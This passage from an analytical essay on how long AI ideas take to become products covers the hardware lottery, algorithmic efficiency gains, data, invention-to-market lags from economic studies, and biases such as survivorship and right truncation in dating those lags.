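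Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes about two billion operations, with each number used in 1,000 multiplications. The multiplications don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, is good at long sequences of varied instructions, which it carries out largely one after another. It also fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel, and can spend much of a large matrix multiplication waiting for them. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units working at once. A well-written program loads a block of numbers onto the chip and uses each one many times before fetching more.

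Researchers had been asking for parallel hardware since the early 1980s. But ordinary processors became roughly a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so anyone who built a specialised chip risked losing to the next generation of general-purpose ones. Most of the unusual machines that did get built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic programs then popular in AI. A few groups made neural network chips in the 1990s but had too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns, while GPUs survived because people bought them to play video games.

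Hooker illustrates the difference with two systems that learned to recognise cats from unlabelled images. Google's, in 2012, used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues used three servers, each with two four-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Hooker gives the second system's hardware as "two CPU cores and four GPUs", which is too low. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000.

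The GPUs reached this speed only after the team changed its network. The team's first code ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion, because the network's connections did not form the large, regular grids that GPUs handle well. In the revised network, whole blocks of units took input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion operations per second.

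Cheap computing also did not guarantee better results. Coates and colleagues trained another network with 11 billion parameters, about six times as many as in their cat experiment. Its best cat-detecting unit was right 69% of the time, compared with 73% in the smaller network and 65% for guessing. The team suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Ideas that run badly on today's chips

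Google's TPUs and similar chips are even more specialised for matrix multiplication than GPUs. Hooker argues that they make mainstream research cheaper and unusual ideas more expensive to try. She gives the example of capsule networks, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very inefficiently on GPUs and TPUs. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, put part of the blame on software. Engineers hand-tune a few large routines for each chip, and a researcher whose idea doesn't fit one of them gets poor performance.

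A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it makes commercial sense only if people will use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design chips for methods that already earn money.

Capsule networks are weak evidence that hardware is holding back good ideas. They made as many mistakes on small photographs as early convolutional networks did. Slow chips don't cause such mistakes, but they may have discouraged people from improving the method. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

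Researchers can also adapt an idea to existing chips. DeltaNet was slow on GPUs for three years, until they reorganised its calculations.

In 2020 Hooker thought the next AI breakthrough might require an entirely different combination of algorithm, hardware and software. Instead, ChatGPT and the reasoning models came from transformers, which run extremely well on GPUs. This is some evidence against Hooker's guess but not against the hardware lottery, because an idea that runs badly on existing chips rarely gets the large experiments that could show its value.

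### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much of the progress since LeCun's postcode network had depended on faster computers. He rebuilt a version of it from 1989 with 9,760 parameters. On the processor of a laptop, training took about 90 seconds instead of three days on the original workstation, roughly 3,000 times less. The 1989 images have apparently been lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection. He kept the original number of training examples and then made a series of changes:

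| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 new digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 |
| Modern error measure | 87 |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Also dropout and the "below zero, output zero" rule | 32 |
| 1989 methods with seven times as many examples | 54 |
| Modern methods with seven times as many examples | 24 |

Modern ideas alone removed about 60% of the mistakes, and extra data alone removed about a third. One of those ideas was dropout, which switches off some units at random during training to make it harder for the network to memorise its examples. The most useful single change was shifting the images, which is a way of getting more data out of the same examples.

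All the modern methods together lengthened training about fourfold, so training would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989, which would have been inconvenient but possible. For this task, LeCun's team lacked ideas more than computing power. The extra data would have been harder to use. Karpathy made 100 passes over 50,000 examples, about 30 times as much training as in the original, which would have taken the workstation three months.

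But slow computers also make ideas harder to find. Anyone testing a change in 1989 had to wait three days for the result, and in that time Karpathy could have run nearly 3,000 tests. He also knew which ideas had worked. Even so, he soon ran out of improvements that helped such a small network, and thought that going much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. Many later inventions, such as the shortcuts between layers in Google's translator, mainly help large networks.

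### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

Researchers usually measure progress in language-model methods by how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs a tenth as much is 10 times more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, would give only a 32-fold gain over a decade, so on these figures better methods mattered far more than better chips.

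Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had made training more efficient. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together made a modern transformer only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, which is 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

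Their explanation is that the largest gains are scale-dependent, growing with the amount of compute. Suppose a new design and an old one have the same loss in a small experiment, but as compute (C) increases, the new design's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.10 and the old design's in proportion to C^−0.08. With 10,000 times the compute, the new design's loss falls by a factor of 2.5 (10,000^0.10). The old design needs 100,000 times the original compute to match this (100,000^0.08 is also 2.5). At that scale, the new design is ten times as efficient as the old one, although neither design has changed.

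The experiments showed this pattern for the transformer. To reach a modest loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for leading models in 2023, and broke down the total gain as follows:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
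| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The second row shows the gain from correcting a mistake in the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which led developers to make their models too big and train them on too little text. The mistake hardly mattered in small experiments but wasted a lot of compute in large ones. The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

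The 352 is the least certain number in the table. As Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extending a line across about five orders of magnitude. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the two slopes was changed by 25% in either direction, but that doesn't test whether the lines stay straight. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

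The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Ho says that if one critic is right, the growth rate in that study could be up to nine times too high. The estimates he collected of the annual gain range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error margins. His own best guess, which also covers the training that follows text prediction, is about tenfold a year.

A contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible gives a steadier measure, because the model size and the data stay the same. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the winning entries to estimate that efficiency at this scale rose about 1.6-fold per year starting in 2019. This fits the view that much of what looked like many new ideas was a few ideas becoming more valuable as companies used more compute.

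Good ideas are also harder to recognise when their benefits depend on scale. A researcher with a small budget may test a new design only on small models, find it no better than the old one or slightly worse, and give up on it. Chain-of-thought prompting would have failed such a test, since it made small models worse at school mathematics.

### Steven Byrnes's reading

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach's results and agrees that the transformer mattered most. Apart from the transformer and the correction to the scaling laws, he thinks improvements to the core learning method have added up to less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

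Byrnes gives more weight to kinds of progress that Gundlach's experiments did not cover, such as methods for handling long texts, better data, and software that makes fuller use of each chip. As a rough check, he uses nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips, and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

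He also suspected that Gundlach's accounting was too neat, because it seemed to explain all of Epoch's estimate while leaving out the methods for long texts, which should explain some of it. This objection is weaker against the current version of the paper, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Those methods could be part of that factor.

The two also draw different lessons. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress in methods could slow if compute stops growing, and that further large gains may depend on finding new architectures. Byrnes focuses more on what happens after someone finds one. He believes that people working on a new approach quickly get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. If he is right, a new paradigm could take little time to engineer. He admits that language models are not very strong evidence for this, and they were developed while compute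 was growing fast.

### The case for data

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross offered a different explanation in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). He compared the age of the main algorithm behind six well-known advances with the age of the main dataset:

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
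| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's image classifier GoogLeNet | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari program | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for major breakthroughs often exist before the right data is available.

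Six cases are too few to establish this, and he chose them from the most publicised successes. A fair test would also count the datasets that led to nothing within three years. Some of the entries are also doubtful. The essay describes the 1994 result as human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, but even the neural networks of 2012 made many mistakes on telephone conversations. Deep Blue owed much of its strength to examining about 200 million positions per second, which no collection of chess games could have provided.

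The comparison is also biased towards finding that data set the pace. Teams usually train on the newest suitable dataset, so the dataset will tend to be new whether or not a lack of data was the obstacle. They usually choose their computers the same way, so a column in the table for the age of the chips would probably show small numbers too, and it would be just as easy to conclude that hardware had been holding AI back.

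Wissner-Gross thought in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams or write long creative works within a few years, given the right data. Language models did learn to do such things, but they used far more compute and the transformer, which came out a year later. If Gundlach's extrapolation is right, LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as transformers did.

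*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tested this more directly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small language models with different combinations of methods and public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so the newer data would have helped the older methods too.

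These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and from a set of fairly easy tests. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection may help them more than it helps large ones. The experiment also starts after the transformer was invented, so it excludes the biggest improvement in Gundlach's table. Gundlach thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by using more text and repeating it less, even if the text were no better.

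The supply of training data also depends increasingly on compute. AlphaGo learned partly from its own games, and reasoning models learn from their own solutions. When a program can check the results, a company with enough chips can generate much of its own training data.

### Waiting for chips or data

If hardware set the pace, the engineering time for a new idea would depend on the calculations it requires. An idea that consists mainly of large matrix multiplications could run in existing data centres immediately. The two and a half years from STaR to OpenAI's first reasoning model would then be a better guide to how long it would take than the decades neural networks spent waiting for GPUs. An idea that runs badly on GPUs might have to wait until somebody finds a version that suits them, as happened with DeltaNet, or two to three years for a new chip. Hooker estimates a lead time of 10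 to 20 years for hardware made from new materials.

An AI idea that shows its value only at large scale could be delayed even if existing chips can run it, because someone would have to pay for a large test before knowing whether the idea works.

If data sets the pace, how long an idea takes depends on the training data it needs. Ordinary text is already available, as are mathematics problems and programming tasks with answers that software can check. Training AI to do a whole job might require records of people doing it for months, which few employers keep in a usable form. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of such examples for every job, and that collecting them could take years or decades. It predicts that data shortages will slow AI down but not stop its progress from accelerating.

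Suitable chips and data do not guarantee a short wait. Diffusion models had both in 2015, at least for tiny photographs, but took another five years to produce results that impressed other researchers.

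## How long other inventions took to reach the market

Economists have measured how long inventions from spinning machines to mobile phones took to reach users. Their averages range from about seven to 45 years, so people on either side of the AGI debate can cite one that supports their view. Much of the difference comes from the studies using different start and end points.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

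The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological progress into three stages. Invention is the creation of a new idea or device. Innovation, in this narrow sense, is its first commercial use. Diffusion is its spread to more people, firms and countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) treats diffusion as the stage that brings most of the economic benefit, and warns that even a clearly better technology may spread slowly.

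For an AI method, invention corresponds to the idea date and innovation to the first product date. Diffusion starts at the first product and continues past mass use, so studies of diffusion are of little help in estimating when AGI will arrive.

### From invention to first sale

In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) measured the time from the idea behind each of nine "cracking" processes to its first commercial plant. Cracking splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that work as petrol. The median time was 13 years, and the range was 5 to 24.

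Enos also collected dates for 35 other products and processes, chosen because their dates were easy to find. Their mean interval was 13.6 years, but the median was 8. The mean would be 9 without three very slow cases, the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53). Freon, a refrigerant, took one year. Of the 35, 22 were in commercial use within ten years, and six took more than twenty.

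People sometimes work on an invention for only part of the time it takes to reach the market. The inventor W. W. Odell applied for a patent on the main idea behind fluid catalytic cracking in 1929, and the first commercial plant opened in 1942. Most of the development took place in the last five of those 13 years. A group of oil companies wanted an alternative to a successful process that their competitors controlled, so they set out to invent one that avoided its patents. As with diffusion models before 2020, years passed before somebody with a strong reason to work on the idea took it up.

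Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, measured the lag from a later starting point. He surveyed 76 large American firms about products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985 and that, without recent academic research, they could not have developed or would have developed at least a year later. On average, about seven years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. If a product needed several findings, Mansfield counted from the last one, so a product introduced in 1985 that relied on findings from 1972 and 1978 would have a lag of seven years.

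This fits well with the argument that AGI is missing one idea. If that argument is right, engineering time starts when somebody finds the last idea, however old the others are. The seven-year average may be too low, though, because Mansfield's survey left out research more than 15 years old, so it could not record a longer lag. An earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit, found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. The two samples differ in other ways, but the similar averages suggest that the 15-year limit is not the only reason for the low figure. According to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, a summary of Mansfield's follow-up survey of 77 firms, the lag was significantly shorter for products introduced between 1986 and 1994.

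*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) studied 13 successful technologies, including solar panels, cars and cash machines. The study generally counted from the first laboratory test of a prototype, which is closer to a demonstration than to the original idea. Even so, the median time to reach the market was 18 years. The median was 10 years for products that replaced something people already used, such as flat-screen televisions, 21 for products that created new markets, and 24 for ways of generating electricity.

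### From first sale to general use

Gross and colleagues measured the time until the number of products in use first reached a fifth of its peak. For technologies whose use was still growing, they took the latest figure as the peak. The median total time was 32 years, and times ranged from 20 years for flat-screen televisions to 69 for the car.

The longest averages come from studies of how technologies spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Records rarely show exactly when a country started using a technology, so the economists estimated the date from how its use grew. In their model, growth is fast just after a technology arrives and then slows, so fast growth suggests a recent arrival.

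The time countries took to adopt steam and motor ships varied widely. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. In the working version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. That is a lag of 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria, so an average over many countries mostly measures how long the rest of the world took to catch up. The method is also rough. For nearly a third of the combinations of country and technology, it gave an adoption date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn excluded those cases.

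Fink and colleagues extended this work to newer technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Among medical procedures, it was 14 years for kidney transplants and 13 for heart surgery, though these estimates cover only 24 and 16 countries respectively. The shortest lag was two years, for 4G mobile networks, while solar power took 56. The choice of start date explains some of this difference, because the study counts 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009 but solar power from a laboratory cell built in 1954.

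| Study | Sample | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos | 9 oil-refining processes | underlying idea | first commercial plant | median 13 years |
| Enos | 35 other products and processes | earliest idea of the product | first commercial use or sale | median 8 years |
| Mansfield | 76 American firms, 1975–85 | last academic finding needed | first commercial introduction | mean about 7 years |
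| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | first laboratory test | a fifth of peak use | median 32 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 technologies, 166 countries | invention | adoption in each country | mean 45 years |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | invention | adoption in each country | mean 41 years |

Butler Lampson's figure for computing technologies, about twenty years from first conception to a billion-dollar industry, falls in the middle of this range.

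### What makes the wait long or short

Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies account for about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries. Electric motors are the classic example of a slow technology. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from them to the machines. Replacing the engine with a single big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft.

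Factory owners had to rearrange their factories before they saw productivity gains from electricity, and those gains took nearly forty years to appear. Electricity was on sale for that whole period, so the entire delay counts as diffusion.

The car depended on even more outside investment, including roads, fuel stations and repair shops. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1885, its arrival on the American market to the Ford Model T in 1908, and its widespread use to 1954, when the number of American household vehicles first passed a fifth of the 2014 total of 258 million. The last date seems late given how common cars were in the 1920s, and it surprised the researchers too. They explain that the American car market kept growing for most of the century as the population and incomes grew. The 69 years from invention to widespread use therefore partly reflect the country's growth rather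 than the difficulty of building a good car.

Regulation can hold back a technology that already works. Companies in France and Japan bought the first large combined-cycle gas turbines, an efficient type of power plant, in 1970. From 1975 to 1990, European rules restricted the use of gas to generate electricity, and Britain's first commercial plant of this kind opened only in 1990. The technology then took five years to reach a fifth of its peak capacity there. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property. Some of that time goes into adapting each crop to local soil, climate and pests.

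Inventions tend to reach widespread use sooner when they can rely on existing services and buying habits. Flat-screen televisions took 20 years to go from invention to widespread use, compared with 44 years for the older cathode-ray tube sets. When flat screens went on sale, broadcasters were already transmitting programmes and households were used to buying televisions.

WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, while the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread around the world. Users already had phones or computers and an internet connection, so OpenAI did not have to ship them anything. But this comparison starts at the release date. Counting from the transformer paper adds more than five years, which is nearly all of the total wait.

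### Where a new AI method fits

A new AI method has several features associated with short waits. If it runs on existing chips, companies don't have to build factories to make it. They can offer it through chatbots and other services that people already use, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model. Enos also noticed that the wait tended to be shorter when inventors tried to commercialise their own inventions. AI companies often do this, whereas Seppo Linnainmaa had no product in mind when he described backpropagation in 1970.

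On this view, the closest comparison is with the replacement products that Gross and colleagues studied, which took a median of 10 years to get from laboratory to market. That comparison rests on only five products, and deciding what counts as a replacement is partly subjective. The researchers treat the car as a new kind of product but admit that one could call it a replacement for the horse. If the car is counted as a replacement, the median time from invention to widespread use becomes 28 years for replacements and 27 for new kinds of product, so replacements no longer appear to spread faster. They still reach the market sooner, in 11 years compared with 19.

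The same doubt applies to AGI, which could be a better version of today's AI models or something as new as the car was. What developers would have to build is probably a better guide to when the first product would arrive. A method that needs new chips, new robots or years of records from real workplaces is more like a power station than a flat-screen television.

Older AI methods took longer to reach a product than most of the inventions in Enos's list. Backpropagation took about 25 years and LSTM networks took 18, while the median in his list was 8. Some of this gap arises because Enos dated each of his 35 products from when someone first conceived of it "in substantially its commercial form". Linnainmaa's thesis was very far from a cheque reader, but LeCun's 1989 network for reading postcodes was quite close to one. Counted from that network, backpropagation took between five and nine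 years, which is typical of Enos's list. The transformer took two years and trained reasoning models took two and a half, both much less than his median.

Estimates of how long software takes to spread are much longer. Brooks, for example, gives twenty years or more. One of his examples is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows went on to dominate personal computers. Linux, a free relative of Unix, now runs on most of the systems behind online services and on billions of mobile devices.

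AI has some costs that ordinary software does not. Copying a large model is cheap, but running it for millions of people takes chips, electricity and data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* still gives only one to four years for coding assistants, with another three to five for medical AI. Programmers can try a new assistant on their own computers, while a hospital must first consider patient safety and regulation.

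The most relevant figures for the arrival of AGI are therefore those that measure the time to first commercial use. The medians or averages for Enos's and Mansfield's samples were about 7 to 13 years. An AI method that fits existing chips and services would probably be at the short end of that range or below it. Comin and Hobijn's 45-year figure would matter to a government planning for AGI's economic effects, but it is a poor reason to think that nobody could build AGI soon.

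## How the choice of dates and cases changes the answer

In the AI cases covered so far, the time from idea to mass use ranges from two years to at least sixty, and newer ideas have mostly taken less time. Much of this pattern could come from which dates people choose and which cases they can see, even if AI ideas mature no faster than before.

### The AI cases side by side

| Case | Idea | Demonstration | First product | Mass use | Idea to mass use | Demonstration to first product |
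|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1959 | 1992 | by 1995 | 2019 or later | at least 60 years | up to 3 years |
| Vision (convolutional networks) | 1980 | 1989 | mid-1990s | by 1998 | up to 18 years | about 6 years |
| Neural speech recognition | late 1980s | 2010 | 2012 | 2012 | about 24 years | 2 years |
| Neural translation | 1997 | 2014 to 2015 | 2016 | 2016 to 2017 | 19 to 20 years | 1 to 2 years |
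| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | 7 years | 1 year |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Trained reasoning | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 years | under 1 year |

The same seven rows can support a slow or a fast estimate, depending on the dates chosen. The median is 18 years from idea to mass use but 2 years from demonstration to first product. Leaving out one case, reinforcement learning, also cuts the mean time from idea to mass use from about 19 years to about 12. That row is the least consistent, because its first three dates are for temporal-difference learning in board games and its last is for other methods on YouTube. For the transformer, the time from idea to mass use rises from two years to five if mass use is dated from ChatGPT instead of Google Search.

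### One history, many delays

Deep learning can supply almost any figure. This table gives the years from each event on the left to each event at the top:

| Start | Cheque readers, mid-1990s | AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model neurons, 1943 | about 52 | 69 | 79 |
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | about 25 | 42 | 52 |
| Famous backpropagation paper, 1986 | about 9 | 26 | 36 |
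| LeCun's postcode reader, 1989 | about 6 | 23 | 33 |
| ImageNet, 2009 | – | 3 | 13 |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A later end date adds the time taken by other inventions. The 52 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to ChatGPT include the time it took to discover attention, the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which ChatGPT also needed. Mansfield's rule, which counts from the last finding a product needed, would count from 2017 for ChatGPT and give five years.

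Any invention with many uses has several possible end dates. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, lists uses people had found for the laser within 30 years of its invention, including navigation, chemical research, surgery and compact discs. Each of those uses spread at its own pace.

Another possible starting date is when an invention first became feasible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to ask whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. In most cases they could not. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio, which arrived in about 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, only about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Exceptions included the stethoscope, general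 anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which could have come much earlier.

Measured from when the idea became feasible, AlexNet was quick, since it came three years after ImageNet. Diffusion models were slower, because a university group could have afforded to train a small one in 2015. But this measure leaves out the wait for missing parts, such as the 80 years that someone who wanted to fly in 1800 had to wait for the engine. The short waits after feasibility are therefore a guide to how soon AGI will arrive only if today's chips and data are already good enough for it, which nobody can know before finding the idea.

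### Start dates that move backwards

Once a method succeeds, people look for precursors, and each earlier one they find moves the idea date back. Backpropagation can be dated to 1986, 1974, 1970 or 1960, depending on how closely a precursor has to match the later method. Accepting Schmidhuber's claims about his 1991 work would likewise move the transformer's idea date back by decades.

Choosing a start date is difficult even for the statistical methods used to study waiting times. The best-known of these, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is named after Kaplan and Meier, who published a paper on it in 1958. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) traces the formula to a 1912 paper by Böhmer, 46 years earlier. The 2024 text doesn't settle when the first machine-learning version appeared, because that depends on whether methods from 1981 count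 as machine learning, and their inventors might not have thought so.

This drift makes old methods seem to have taken longer to develop than new ones. Historians have had 40 years to look for precursors of the 1986 paper, but only four to look for precursors of STaR, the 2022 method for training a model on its own solutions. Even so, the start date for reasoning models can already be moved back to 2020 or 2017.

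The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues for later start dates. It holds that inventing something means inventing a practical version of it. By this standard, Edison's laboratory invented the light bulb, because earlier bulbs were too expensive or burned out too quickly. Neural networks that read digits would likewise date from 1989 at the earliest.

A fixed rule for choosing the start date would at least treat old and new methods alike. The rule could be to count only from work that the successful team knew about. Backpropagation would then start with Rumelhart's rediscovery in 1982, and diffusion would still start in 2015, because Jonathan Ho built on the paper from that year. But this rule leaves out the years when a useful paper existed and nobody who needed it had read it.

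### Ideas that never arrived

Few people write histories of methods that led nowhere, so lists of delays usually contain only successes, and conclusions drawn from them suffer from survivorship bias. Failures are better documented in medicine. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, Ioannidis (2006) followed up 101 articles published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a major new way to treat or prevent disease.

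| Stage reached | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| Evaluated in a randomised trial by 2003 | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| In licensed use | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

A history of successful treatments would include the one in wide use and perhaps the other four that were licensed. Findings with an author from industry were roughly ten times as likely to reach human trials, so the odds may be better in AI, where companies do much of the research.

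Obscure papers have much worse odds. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, looked at medical papers from 1980 to 2007 that averaged no more than one citation a year for their first five years. Over the next five years, 5,247 of them averaged at least five citations a year and about 4.3 million did not, so roughly one in 800 revived. Among papers from around 2000, revival was about eight times rarer when the obscure period was twice as long. Most papers do not contain a new technology, so these figures do not measure how often inventions fail.

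Many ideas in AI have failed too. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer under identical conditions. Most of the claimed gains disappeared or were no bigger than the differences between runs with different random starting points. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested 20 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and 10 of them at 3 billion. Most still failed to carry over. Some could still help at a much larger scale, since small tests can miss benefits that grow with compute.

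Survivorship bias distorts estimates of the wait for AGI more in discovery time than in engineering time. Engineering time starts once somebody has found an idea that works, so past successes are a fair guide to it. Failures matter more for discovery time, because researchers may have to try many wrong ideas first. If one promising idea in 20 works, as with the licensed treatments, and each takes a year to test, a team working alone should expect to spend about 20 years finding one that works.

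Lists of successes can also make engineering look slower than it usually is, because people remember striking delays. The 42 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to AlexNet make a better story than the two uneventful years another method took to get into a product.

### Why recent waits look short

An idea published in 2022 that takes ten years to mature won't appear in a table of mature methods until 2032, so it is missing from a table made in 2026. Statisticians call it right truncation when cases are missing because they haven't finished yet.

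Suppose that researchers publish ten ideas a year. Half always take 5 years to mature, the other half always take 30, and nothing ever changes. Somebody who looks back from 2026 and counts only the mature ideas will find this:

| Ideas published | Number | Mature by 2026 | Average wait of the mature ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 to 1996 | 200 | 200 | 17.5 years |
| 1997 to 2021 | 250 | 125 | 5 years |

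The average appears to have fallen by more than two-thirds because it leaves out the slow half of the newer ideas, which have not matured yet. The slow ideas from 1997 will mature in 2027, and those from 2021 will mature in 2051.

Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak. If patients are recorded only after they fall ill, anyone infected last week who is already in the records must have fallen ill quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring this can make the average delay look too short.

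Sorting the ideas by the year they matured solves the problem only if the number of new ideas each year stays constant. That number is constant in this example, so five ideas from 2021 and five from 1996 mature in 2026, and their average wait is 17.5 years. If researchers had published 50 ideas in 2021 and 10 in 1996, 25 fast ideas and 5 slow ones would mature in 2026, and the average would be about 9 years. A growing epidemic creates the same bias, because recent infections outnumber older ones.

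The AI table has this weakness too. By 2026, the longest lag it could show was 11 years for an idea from 2015, 9 for one from 2017 and 4 for one from 2022. All are below the median of 18, so the lags in the last three rows would have been short even if AI ideas matured no faster than before. The recent lags from demonstration to product are better evidence. Neural speech recognition, for example, could have taken up to 16 years to become a product after 2010, but it took two. Still, the table leaves out any method that did well in a demonstration around that time and never became a product.

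At least one falling trend is probably real. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measured how long language models take to reach their peak use in scientific research. The time fell by 27% with each later release year, from about four years for models released in 2019 to about a year and a half for those released in 2023. The data end in 2025, which could exaggerate the decline because a 2023 model could not have shown a four-year wait. Trišović also left out models whose use was still rising, but 57 of the 62 models had a clear peak. When Trišović kept only the models with longer records, the trend weakened slightly, whereas it should have disappeared if the 2025 cutoff alone had caused it. The trend, however, concerns how quickly scientists move from one finished product to the next.

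Missing early data can create a false trend as well. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that patents had become much less disruptive since 1980. They used the CD index, which is high when later patents cite an invention without citing the older work it built on:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later patents that cite only the invention, B the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and R the number that cite only the predecessors. With F = 10, B = 30 and R = 60, the index, (F − B)/(F + B + R), is −0.2. If the predecessors are missing from the data, all 40 patents that cite the invention appear to cite only the invention, and the other 60 are not counted, so the index rises to 1. The *Nature* study left out citations to patents from before 1976, which made inventions from around 1980 look unusually original. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive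 Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) restored those citations and found that their omission had caused 88% of the reported decline.

### Counting the ideas that are still waiting

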